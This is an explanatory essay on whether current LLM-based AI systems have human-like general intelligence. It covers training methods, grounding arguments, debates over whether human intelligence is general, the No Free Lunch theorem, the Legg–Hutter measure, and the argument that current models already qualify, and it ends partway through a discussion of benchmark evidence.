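# Do Current AI Systems Have the Generality of Human Intelligence? Prediction, Grounding and the Physical World

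## The systems in question and the argument about them

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use in 2026, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write software, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer. Each is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then refine with further training. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a system has general intelligence, roughly the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem. Some hold that it already does, while others hold that it cannot have the kind that people have, because people's words and concepts are tied to a physical world that they see, handle and move through, and an LLM's are tied only to data. Both sides cite facts about how developers make these systems.

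### Learning to predict text

The first and largest stage is pre-training. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more probable in that context (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). As a by-product, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

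The measure of error, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Suppose the text is "The kettle is on the stove", and the network, having seen the first five words, gives "stove" a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. At a probability of 1 the loss would be zero, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Three successive tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 give 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30, which is minus the logarithm of 0.1, the probability of all three together. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the same objective with the sign reversed,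 as a sum of log probabilities that training maximises.

The loss formula has no term for truth, usefulness or physical objects. But a network cannot reach a low loss on a large and varied body of text by learning only spelling and grammar. The last line of a worked sum, for example, is easier to predict for a system that can do the sum. *RLP* (2025), which traces the objective back to Claude Shannon's work of 1951, reports that predicting tokens across large collections of text produces structure that transfers broadly to other tasks. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, contrasts LLMs with earlier algorithms that developers trained for a single job, such as predicting house prices or playing Go, and attributes the difference to the range of topics on the public web.

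### Refinement by examples, ratings and checks

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well follow a quiz question with another question instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of labelled examples at thousands to millions.

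The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgments. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, developers first choose prompts that could draw out bad answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with one true answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and human workers rank the answers by stated norms, which typically include truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developers then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because the reward model can rate far more outputs than people could read.

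Some tasks don't require human ratings. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) gives mathematical problems and code generation as examples. A program can compare the final answer with a known one, or run the code and see whether it works. Training then maximises the expected reward. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a problem in three out of ten attempts, its expected reward is 0.3. Training shifts probability towards the tokens in the three successful attempts. This method requires a reliable checker, which nobody has for tasks such as writing a eulogy.

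Developers extend the same idea to longer tasks by building simulated environments where a model practises skills such as using a web browser. Ng calls this laborious and says that progress now comes one skill at a time, as engineers collect data or build practice environments for each.

### Images, tools and robots

Most current systems also take in images. One established method, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, trains a network to judge whether an image and a caption belong together, so that a picture of a dog and the phrase "a dog" come to have nearby vectors. Video has proved harder to learn from. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says in a conversation published in *Daedalus* that learning from video by prediction is much harder than learning from text (LeCun and Manyika 2026).

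A model uses tools through the software around it. The model writes a search query or code, and the software runs it and returns the result as further input. Robot control works similarly, with movements as the output. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable "vision-language-action" model, a type of network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into commands for a robot's arms and hands. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the model's training combined real demonstrations, thousands of simulated trials and a dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation with touch recordings.

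Each of these stages brings some contact with the world, and the contacts differ a good deal.

| Stage | What reaches the model | Where the world comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text | Human writing | The writers perceived and acted; the model gets what they wrote down |
| Training on images, sound and video | Recordings | A camera or microphone registered a scene, usually one that a person chose |
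| Fine-tuning | Example answers | The writers' knowledge of what a good answer contains |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | Human judgements of the model's own outputs | The raters' knowledge, including whether a statement is true |
| Reinforcement learning from checkable answers | Results of tests and of running code | A computer responds to what the model produced |
| Use of tools | Search results, program output, screen images | Live software responds to the system's actions |
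| Robot control | Camera images, joint positions, touch readings | Physical objects respond to the system's movements |

In pre-training, a model learns only from records of other agents' dealings with the world. From the rating stage onwards, it gets feedback on what it has done itself. At first this feedback comes from a person reading text, and only a robot gets it from physical objects. Feedback during training has a lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters, whereas a search result or an error message in ordinary use affects the rest of that session and normally leaves the parameters unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise point out that skills a model picks up from examples in its prompt do not persist after the session ends.

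### Whether the product is still a predictive model

A network refined by reinforcement learning still computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software still picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Many versions of reinforcement learning also keep the model close to its starting point. *Wisdom of the Crowd* describes a penalty, the KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term, that discourages large departures from a reference model, commonly the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of an output and the old one. For example, if the refined model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. Training multiplies this by a weight that the developers choose and subtracts the result from the reward.

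Reinforcement learning, however, changes what the probabilities mean. After pre-training, a probability of 0.25 for "stove" is an estimate of how often similar text continues with "stove". After reinforcement learning, it is closer to the system's disposition to produce the word, given what has earned reward. For example, a popular misconception may be the most likely continuation of a question in web text, but a model will give it a low probability if raters have marked down answers that repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the goals it serves by doing so, which they say include producing factually correct statements.

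Recent training methods make prediction and reward-based training even harder to separate. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) hides a segment of text, has the model predict it, and rewards the model according to how closely the prediction matches the original. "It only predicts the next word" therefore accurately describes the form of the output but is a poor guide to what the training has selected for. An argument against the generality of these systems needs a better basis than the word "predictive", and the most serious one concerns where their data come from.

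### The argument from missing contact

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is general.
2. Its generality depends on contact with the physical world.
3. Current systems lack that contact.
4. Therefore current systems lack that kind of generality.

Premise 1 looks safe, although some researchers deny it. Defenders of the argument focus mostly on premises 2 and 3. Erik Larson, in *The top 5 misconceptions about AI*, holds that living things form their concepts in tight loops of perception and action, by trying something, failing and adjusting. He regards texts, images and labels as the residue of that process, and sees no reason to expect that more of it would make up for the missing experience. An essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It maintains that "true" artificial general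 intelligence (AGI, a disputed term for an AI system with general intelligence) needs a physical understanding of the world because many problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols. On this view, LLMs have probably learned collections of rules of thumb for predicting tokens, which leave them with a superficial grasp of reality.

Bakshi (2026) states the case most explicitly in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. He argues that a system trained on text learns that the word "fire" occurs near "heat", "danger" and "smoke", but does not learn what fire is from dealing with fire itself. He lists a connection between symbols and things as one of twenty-three requirements for general intelligence, and lists embodiment separately.

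Premise 2 can mean two things. It may mean that people in fact acquire general intelligence by perceiving and handling things. Studies of infants can support that, and Bakshi cites Jean Piaget's work on how children act on objects before they speak. On this reading, it follows only that current systems acquired whatever generality they have in some other way. Premise 2 may instead mean that nothing could be generally intelligent without perceiving and handling things. That would rule out general intelligence in current systems, but observations of children cannot establish it, because every child has a body and no comparison group is available.

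Bakshi recognizes that humans are the only agreed case of general intelligence, so he keeps a requirement on his list only if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains. This is the right test, but showing that a requirement passes it takes evidence about systems that lack it, and the argument from human development contains no such evidence.

Premise 3 also needs to be more precise. It is false if it means "no contact at all", because, as the table above shows, a model whose code has just failed a test has received information from outside its training text. Defenders must mean contact in which the system itself perceives physical things and acts on them. Bakshi accepts that developers have added images and document retrieval, but denies that either closes the gap, because he thinks images reach the model as one more set of statistical codes. Premise 3 is harder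 to defend for current systems that control robots.

### The rival argument

The rival argument starts from how people judge one another. People credit a new colleague with general intelligence if she can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody prepared her for, and they don't look into her childhood first. Current systems can also handle a wide range of tasks, so according to this argument, denying them the same credit is a double standard.

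Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued along these lines in the *Noema* article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. An unsympathetic blog post from the company Jina AI, *Artificial general intelligence is cursed and science fiction isn't helping*, summarises the article as claiming that LLMs perform with human competence across a wide range of domains, on tasks they were not explicitly trained for, and that although their performance has flaws, so does that of people.

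Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, gives an idea of the competence at issue. It takes in text and images and produces text. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 89.3% for the model on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating an ordinary computer.

The next day Google DeepMind announced that humanoid robots had sorted car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robots used Gemini Robotics 2.5 alongside a second model that tracked the workflow. ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that this was a proof of concept and that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, so the figure is hard to assess.

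On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. The only account of Claude's share of the work comes from Alpöge, who wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the start of December Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) noted that human mathematicians had yet to review the proof.

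Inferring general intelligence from such results assumes that success at one task usually means success at similar ones. This holds for people, so a few observations support broad conclusions about a person's abilities. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that the assumption fails for current AI, which does excellently on some problems and surprisingly badly on others much like them. If so, judging people and machines by the same standard may require more evidence for machines, because each success supports a narrower conclusion about what else they can do.

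### Equal generality and the same kind of generality

The two arguments need not contradict each other, although they appear to, because "as general as a human" and "general in the same way as a human" are different claims. The first means that a system can do, or learn to do, as wide a range of things as a person can. The second concerns what produces that range, for instance concepts built up through perception and action. A system could meet either description without the other. A three-year-old child has general intelligence of the human kind but can do very little of what an adult can. A machine that had learned entirely from records, but could take on any problem a person could, would be as general as a human without being general in the same way.

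Critics of current systems often claim both that the systems are less general than people and that they work differently. Ng says that LLMs are far less general than people, and suggests that people may owe their advantage to continuous learning from feedback or to better representations of what they see. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Better models could overturn that judgement without working any more like people do.

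Performance on a broad enough set of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, is the natural evidence about extent. It is weak evidence about sameness of kind, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Judging sameness of kind requires looking at how the system learns and what its internal states respond to. The argument from missing contact, on the modest reading of premise 2, reaches a conclusion about kind, while the rival argument, if it works, reaches one about extent, so both conclusions could be true of the same system.

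There is a real conflict only if the difference in kind limits the extent. Some defenders of the first argument believe it does, and The Gradient's essay implies this by claiming that many problems cannot be reduced to symbols. This view is testable. If it is correct, there should be tasks that ordinary people can do but that a system trained only on records keeps failing, however many records it has. The system should begin to master those tasks once it can perceive and act for itself.

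## Whether human intelligence is general at all

The argument from missing contact begins with the premise that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, denied this on a podcast in December 2025, saying "There is no such thing as general intelligence." In his view, the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialised, and people are under an illusion when they think of themselves as general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess. He said that people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves broadly. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can.

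Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but he argued that generality depends on what a system could learn in principle. He wrote that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program), so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that people invented chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

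LeCun was talking about how well people do within their actual limits, and Hassabis about what they could learn without those limits. Both could be right, but premise 1 would still need a sense of "general" between theirs.

### The case for calling people specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun himself, make his case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can already do many different things, from walking to planning to abstract thought. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, so that one becomes a plumber and another a mathematician. They call both reasons circular, because both define generality as the range of things humans can do, which makes humans general by definition. On their account, evolution tuned people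 for survival in the physical world, and walking feels easy because survival depended on it, even though it is a hard problem for a computer.

Their central example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but that a program that plays far better is now fairly easy to write. Chess at that level is therefore not especially difficult as a computation, but people can't adapt to it, however hard they train.

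This shows that people's ability at chess is limited, not that the range of things they can do is narrow. A player who could pick up any board game and reach a decent club standard would be more general than an engine that played perfect chess and nothing else. Carlsen also became very strong at a game that none of his ancestors needed to play to survive. But the example does raise the problem of how well a system must perform a task to count as able to do it. Without some minimum, a system that did everything badly would qualify as general, but the usual minimum, human-level performance, favours humans.

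Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that brains may not be even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and that it would matter little if they were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems, and that human intelligence feels general to people because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They propose that AI research should aim instead at what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The proposal resembles the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but they refuse to call such a capacity general. They expect to reach it with a variety of specialised components,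 and they doubt that one system used both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would match a specialised system at either task.

The new goal is hardly narrower than the old one. Its first clause covers every task a person can do, so a system that met it would satisfy many of the definitions of artificial general intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. Its second clause depends on which tasks are useful, and they leave "utility" undefined. They anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that the word matters because a field that takes people as its model of generality will try to imitate them. That is a reason to choose research goals carefully, but it doesn't show that people can't do a wide range of tasks.

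### What the No Free Lunch theorem excludes

Goldfeder and colleagues also have a mathematical argument. They hold that a No Free Lunch theorem makes true generality unattainable. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search, the task of finding a good solution among many candidates by trying some of them. It can be written as follows:

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

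Here $f$ is a problem, meaning a table that gives every candidate a value. $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two search algorithms, $m$ is the number of different candidates that an algorithm has tried, and $d$ is the list of values it found. Each side of the equation sums the probability of finding exactly that list over all possible problems. Since the two sides are equal for every list, any two algorithms have the same average performance. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do worse on the rest. Wolpert and Macready point out that an algorithm that climbs hills is no better on average at finding the highest point of a landscape than one that descends them.

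A similar theorem covers prediction, which is closer to what a learner does. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that, averaged over all ways of sorting items into two classes, every learner correctly classifies exactly 50% of the items it has not seen.

A case with three points is small enough to check by hand. Call the points A, B and C, and let a function assign 0 or 1 to each, which gives eight possible functions. A predictor is given the value at A, which is 1, and has to guess the values at B and C. Four of the eight functions have the value 1 at A. The table counts the correct guesses of three predictors. The first repeats the value at A, the second always guesses the opposite, and the third guesses 1 for B and 0 for C.

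| Values at A, B, C | Repeat (guesses 1, 1) | Opposite (guesses 0, 0) | Mixed (guesses 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct out of 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Across the remaining functions, every predictor gets half its guesses right, because at each unseen point exactly half of those functions have a 1. The same is true of the four functions that begin with 0, so seeing the value at A doesn't help the predictor guess the value at B or C.

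The result depends on giving all eight functions equal weight. Suppose instead that the world favours uniformity, so that the two constant functions (all 0s and all 1s) each turn up 35% of the time and the other six 5% each. Once the predictor has seen a 1 at A, the function "1, 1, 1" has a probability of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, and the other three in the table have 0.1 each. The expected accuracy of the repeating predictor is then

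$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.8$$

The contrary predictor scores 0.2. Neither predictor has changed its method, but one of the methods now suits the problems. Wolpert and Macready similarly point out that a search algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it is used on.

Equal weighting also describes a world very unlike the real one. A function over 1,000 points with two possible outputs can be written as a string of 1,000 zeros and ones, and hardly any such strings have a pattern. One measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the strings of a given length have a description at least $k$ bits shorter than the string. For $k = 11$ that is less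 than one in a thousand. An average over all possible functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. The real world has patterns that people can learn, such as that unsupported objects fall and that animals that look alike tend to behave alike.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simpler problems get more weight than complex ones, some algorithms do better than others on average, and at least one does very well on all structured classification problems without favouring any one class of them. A real computer can only approximate that algorithm, but its existence is enough to refute what the paper reports as a common inference, that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

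The theorem can't show that the world will stay structured. People trust patterns because patterns have held before, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) follows the philosopher David Hume in acknowledging that this reasoning is circular. But the circularity is just as much a problem for specialists. Averaged over all possible problems, a chess engine also does no better than a random guesser, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists to generalists.

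Goldfeder and colleagues need a further premise for that, which is that a system that spreads finite energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none left for each. This would follow if every task needed its own share, but often the same learning serves many tasks. Learning to read, for example, helps a person learn law, cookery and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. How much a general learner loses by its generality is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much the tasks have in common.

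### The Legg–Hutter measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to define intelligence over the widest possible range of problems, with weights that favour the simple ones. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal idea: an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many kinds of environment. The formal version is a single sum:

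$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A person, a chess engine and a thermostat all qualify.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it was right.
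- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves the environment's weight for every extra bit.
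- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In an example with just two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, although both agents have the same unweighted average.

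On this measure, generality is a matter of degree. The scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, and people are somewhere in between. The measure also changes the significance of the "tiny sliver", because its weights add up to a finite total. Beyond some level of complexity, the infinitely many remaining environments together count for very little, so an agent could fail in nearly all possible environments, counted equally, and still score well.

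People may not score well, because an environment with a short program can still be hard for a person. For example, an environment that rewards each correct digit of pi has a short description, but an unaided person would soon be unable to keep up. Nobody can calculate the human score, since no procedure computes $K$ for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

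The weights are open to dispute too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Someone who cared about the problems people actually face would weight the environments differently, and people would probably rank higher as a result.

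### Learning anything, and explaining anything

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't depend on weights, since it concerns what a brain could learn with unlimited resources. But it sets a very low bar. A ten-year-old laptop could also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Requiring the system to be able to *learn* anything computable doesn't help much. *Universal Intelligence* observes that an agent with a very long time may not need much intelligence, because it can try a vast number of solutions until one works. If people are more general than such a program, it is because they find answers quickly and from little experience, and Turing universality doesn't take speed into account.

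David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, makes the bolder claim that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that can be understood at all. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, and argues that human brains can think anything that an artificial thinker could. He argues that the only differences would be in speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

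Deutsch proposes a way the ability to create explanations could have evolved. To copy someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and fills it with kindling, a learner has to guess what each action is for. Early humans therefore needed to create explanations just to pass on their culture. Deutsch points to hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nobody invented anything, and infers that evolution favoured the ability almost entirely because it preserved knowledge rather than because it produced new knowledge. If he is right, people do physics with an ability that evolved for learning to make fires and clothes. However, the long standstill is indirect evidence, and small populations might explain part of it. Deutsch grants that population size affects the rate of progress but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor.

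The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, drew out the two parts of the argument for universality. The first is that the brain's hardware can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, which people can extend with machines. The second concerns software, and whether there are concepts that people could never grasp. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that there are, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Believing in an obstacle that no such aid could remove would mean believing that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

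Patel objected that people differ a great deal. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people are held back by their culture and by what they want to learn, and that they could learn the rest. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies in which identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat the children might explain the similarity. This dispute concerns how easily different people learn, and even if Patel is right, slow and fast learners might ultimately be able to learn the same range of things.

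The step from running programs to understanding explanations is easier to dispute. A commenter in the thread says he could work through an enormous calculation by rote without understanding the result. Similarly, a person might follow every step of an alien mathematician's reasoning by hand and reach the theorem with no idea what it meant. As another commenter points out, Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining, so universal hardware can't settle the matter for him.

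His remarks about apes widen the gap. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. In that case apes already have the right kind of hardware, yet they can't understand quantum theory. This involves nothing supernatural, since quantum theory can be explained, just not to them. Similarly, some other mind might grasp explanations that human minds, as they are now organised, cannot.

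Deutsch argues that the ability to create explanations arrived in a single jump, which people made and apes did not, so there is no higher level for another mind to reach. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls other levels conceivable and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. The history of human science can't settle this, because people would not recognise an explanation beyond them. At most, as one of the commenters says, they would notice that they were confused. When asked what could falsify his related view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that it was a philosophical theory which no experiment could prove wrong. His claim that there is no higher level may be true, but premise 1 would be poorly supported if it depended on that claim.

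### A wide but bounded range

Premise 1 needs only a weaker notion of generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This has the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum but leaves the choice of tasks open. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this choice is unavoidable, because a claim that something is general has no definite meaning until one specifies the tasks, their relative frequency, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

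Majumdar then concludes that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality, because their competence reflects a narrow ecological and cultural range and they fail at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic. This follows only if generality requires competence across every family of tasks, a standard that his own analysis shows no agent can meet. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose the label "AGI", which he applies only to systems that pass set thresholds. But such a change can move an average score only slightly, so it is much less of a problem for a claim about how general a system is than for a label with a pass mark.

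For people, the relevant tasks are those that someone could learn to do within a working life, with ordinary senses, teaching, and aids such as writing. This set excludes unaided chess at the level of the best engines and anything that requires holding thousands of items in mind at once.

It also extends far beyond what evolution selected for. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as excellent adapters "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but people can also do algebra and land aircraft, and evolution selected for neither. Deutsch observes, in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, that the human brain is the only kind of object that can send itself into space and return unharmed, or cool things to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. Such feats surely draw on evolved abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, as Goldfeder and colleagues could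 answer. But then a modest stock of evolved abilities can solve a much larger set of problems than the ones that shaped it, which is a good part of what people mean when they call human intelligence general.

*Universal Intelligence* argues that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play the game, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter's shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, accordingly describes intelligence as the ability to deal with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated".

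Spaceflight and refrigeration near absolute zero are the work of many people, who specialised and built on what earlier generations had written down. No individual can do everything the species can, but one person could learn any of a great many occupations, though not all of them in one lifetime. Anyone comparing an AI system with human intelligence therefore has to specify whether they are comparing it with what one person knows, what one person could learn, or what humanity can do together.

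Premise 1 is true by the second of these standards, and the rest of the argument from missing contact must use the same standard. Bakshi's definition, which requires competence in any domain, would exclude people if "any" covered every computable task. If "any" covers only what a person could learn to do, a current system lacks human generality only if it can't learn some of those things.

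## Generality as breadth of competence

The simplest way to compare an AI system with a person is to look at how many things each can already do. In this sense, a system is general if it performs competently across many domains (breadth) and strongly within each one (depth). Premise 1 uses a slightly different standard, which is what one person could learn to do. But a system does not need to learn what it can already do, so greater breadth leaves fewer things that it might be unable to learn.

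Any measure of breadth needs a list of domains and a minimum level of performance. If $s_i$ is a system's score in domain $i$, out of $n$ domains, and $t$ is the minimum level, then its breadth at that level is

$$B(t) = \frac{\text{number of domains with } s_i \ge t}{n}$$

Suppose one system scores 95, 90, 85, 40 and 20 in five domains, and another scores 65 in all five. Their averages are almost the same, 66 and 65. If competence requires a score of at least 60, the first system is competent in three domains and the second in all five. If it requires at least 80, the first is still competent in three, but the second in none. Two people who agree about every score could therefore disagree about which system is more general because they set different minimums.

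### The argument that current models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current LLMs have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent. The four are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the AI researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Their article appeared in the journal *Nature* that February. The argument runs as follows:

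1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities are broad and deep enough, and clear cases set the standard for "enough".
2. It does not also have to be perfect, master every field, work as a human mind does, or surpass people.
3. People infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour, and the same kind of evidence is good enough for machines.
4. Current LLMs supply that evidence.
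5. Therefore current LLMs have general intelligence.

The standard in the first premise is deliberately loose. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, quotes Chen and colleagues as granting that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they calculate better than anyone. *Turing cycles*, a short reply on another blog, objects that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. A claim about breadth is compatible with this objection, provided that someone lists the abilities.

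The second premise answers several common objections by ruling out requirements that people would also fail. Erika Johnson gives the reasons in the University of California's account of the article. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own field, so a system that sometimes presents false information as fact could still be generally intelligent. Nobody can do every cognitive task, so a system may have gaps. General intelligence also does not require superintelligence, which exceeds human abilities. The premise does not answer the objection that a general intelligence must work as a human mind does, because every person meets that requirement. Chen and colleagues therefore have to argue that the human brain is only one possible cognitive architecture, and that much of what people share comes from their evolutionary history and has nothing to do with intelligence itself.

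Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading LLMs meet the first two, and they don't insist on the third because very few people meet it.

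The step from this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that, if true, would best explain the evidence. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, accepts this form of reasoning but holds that it must consider all the available information, including what people know about how a system came to behave as it does.

### Performance under new conditions

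In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the inference from test results to intelligence. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. They argue that success on benchmarks shows little about whether a system will still perform well when the conditions, the goals or the available information change. Developers have strong financial reasons to train their models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them, and a model trained this way can do well on the test but badly in practice.

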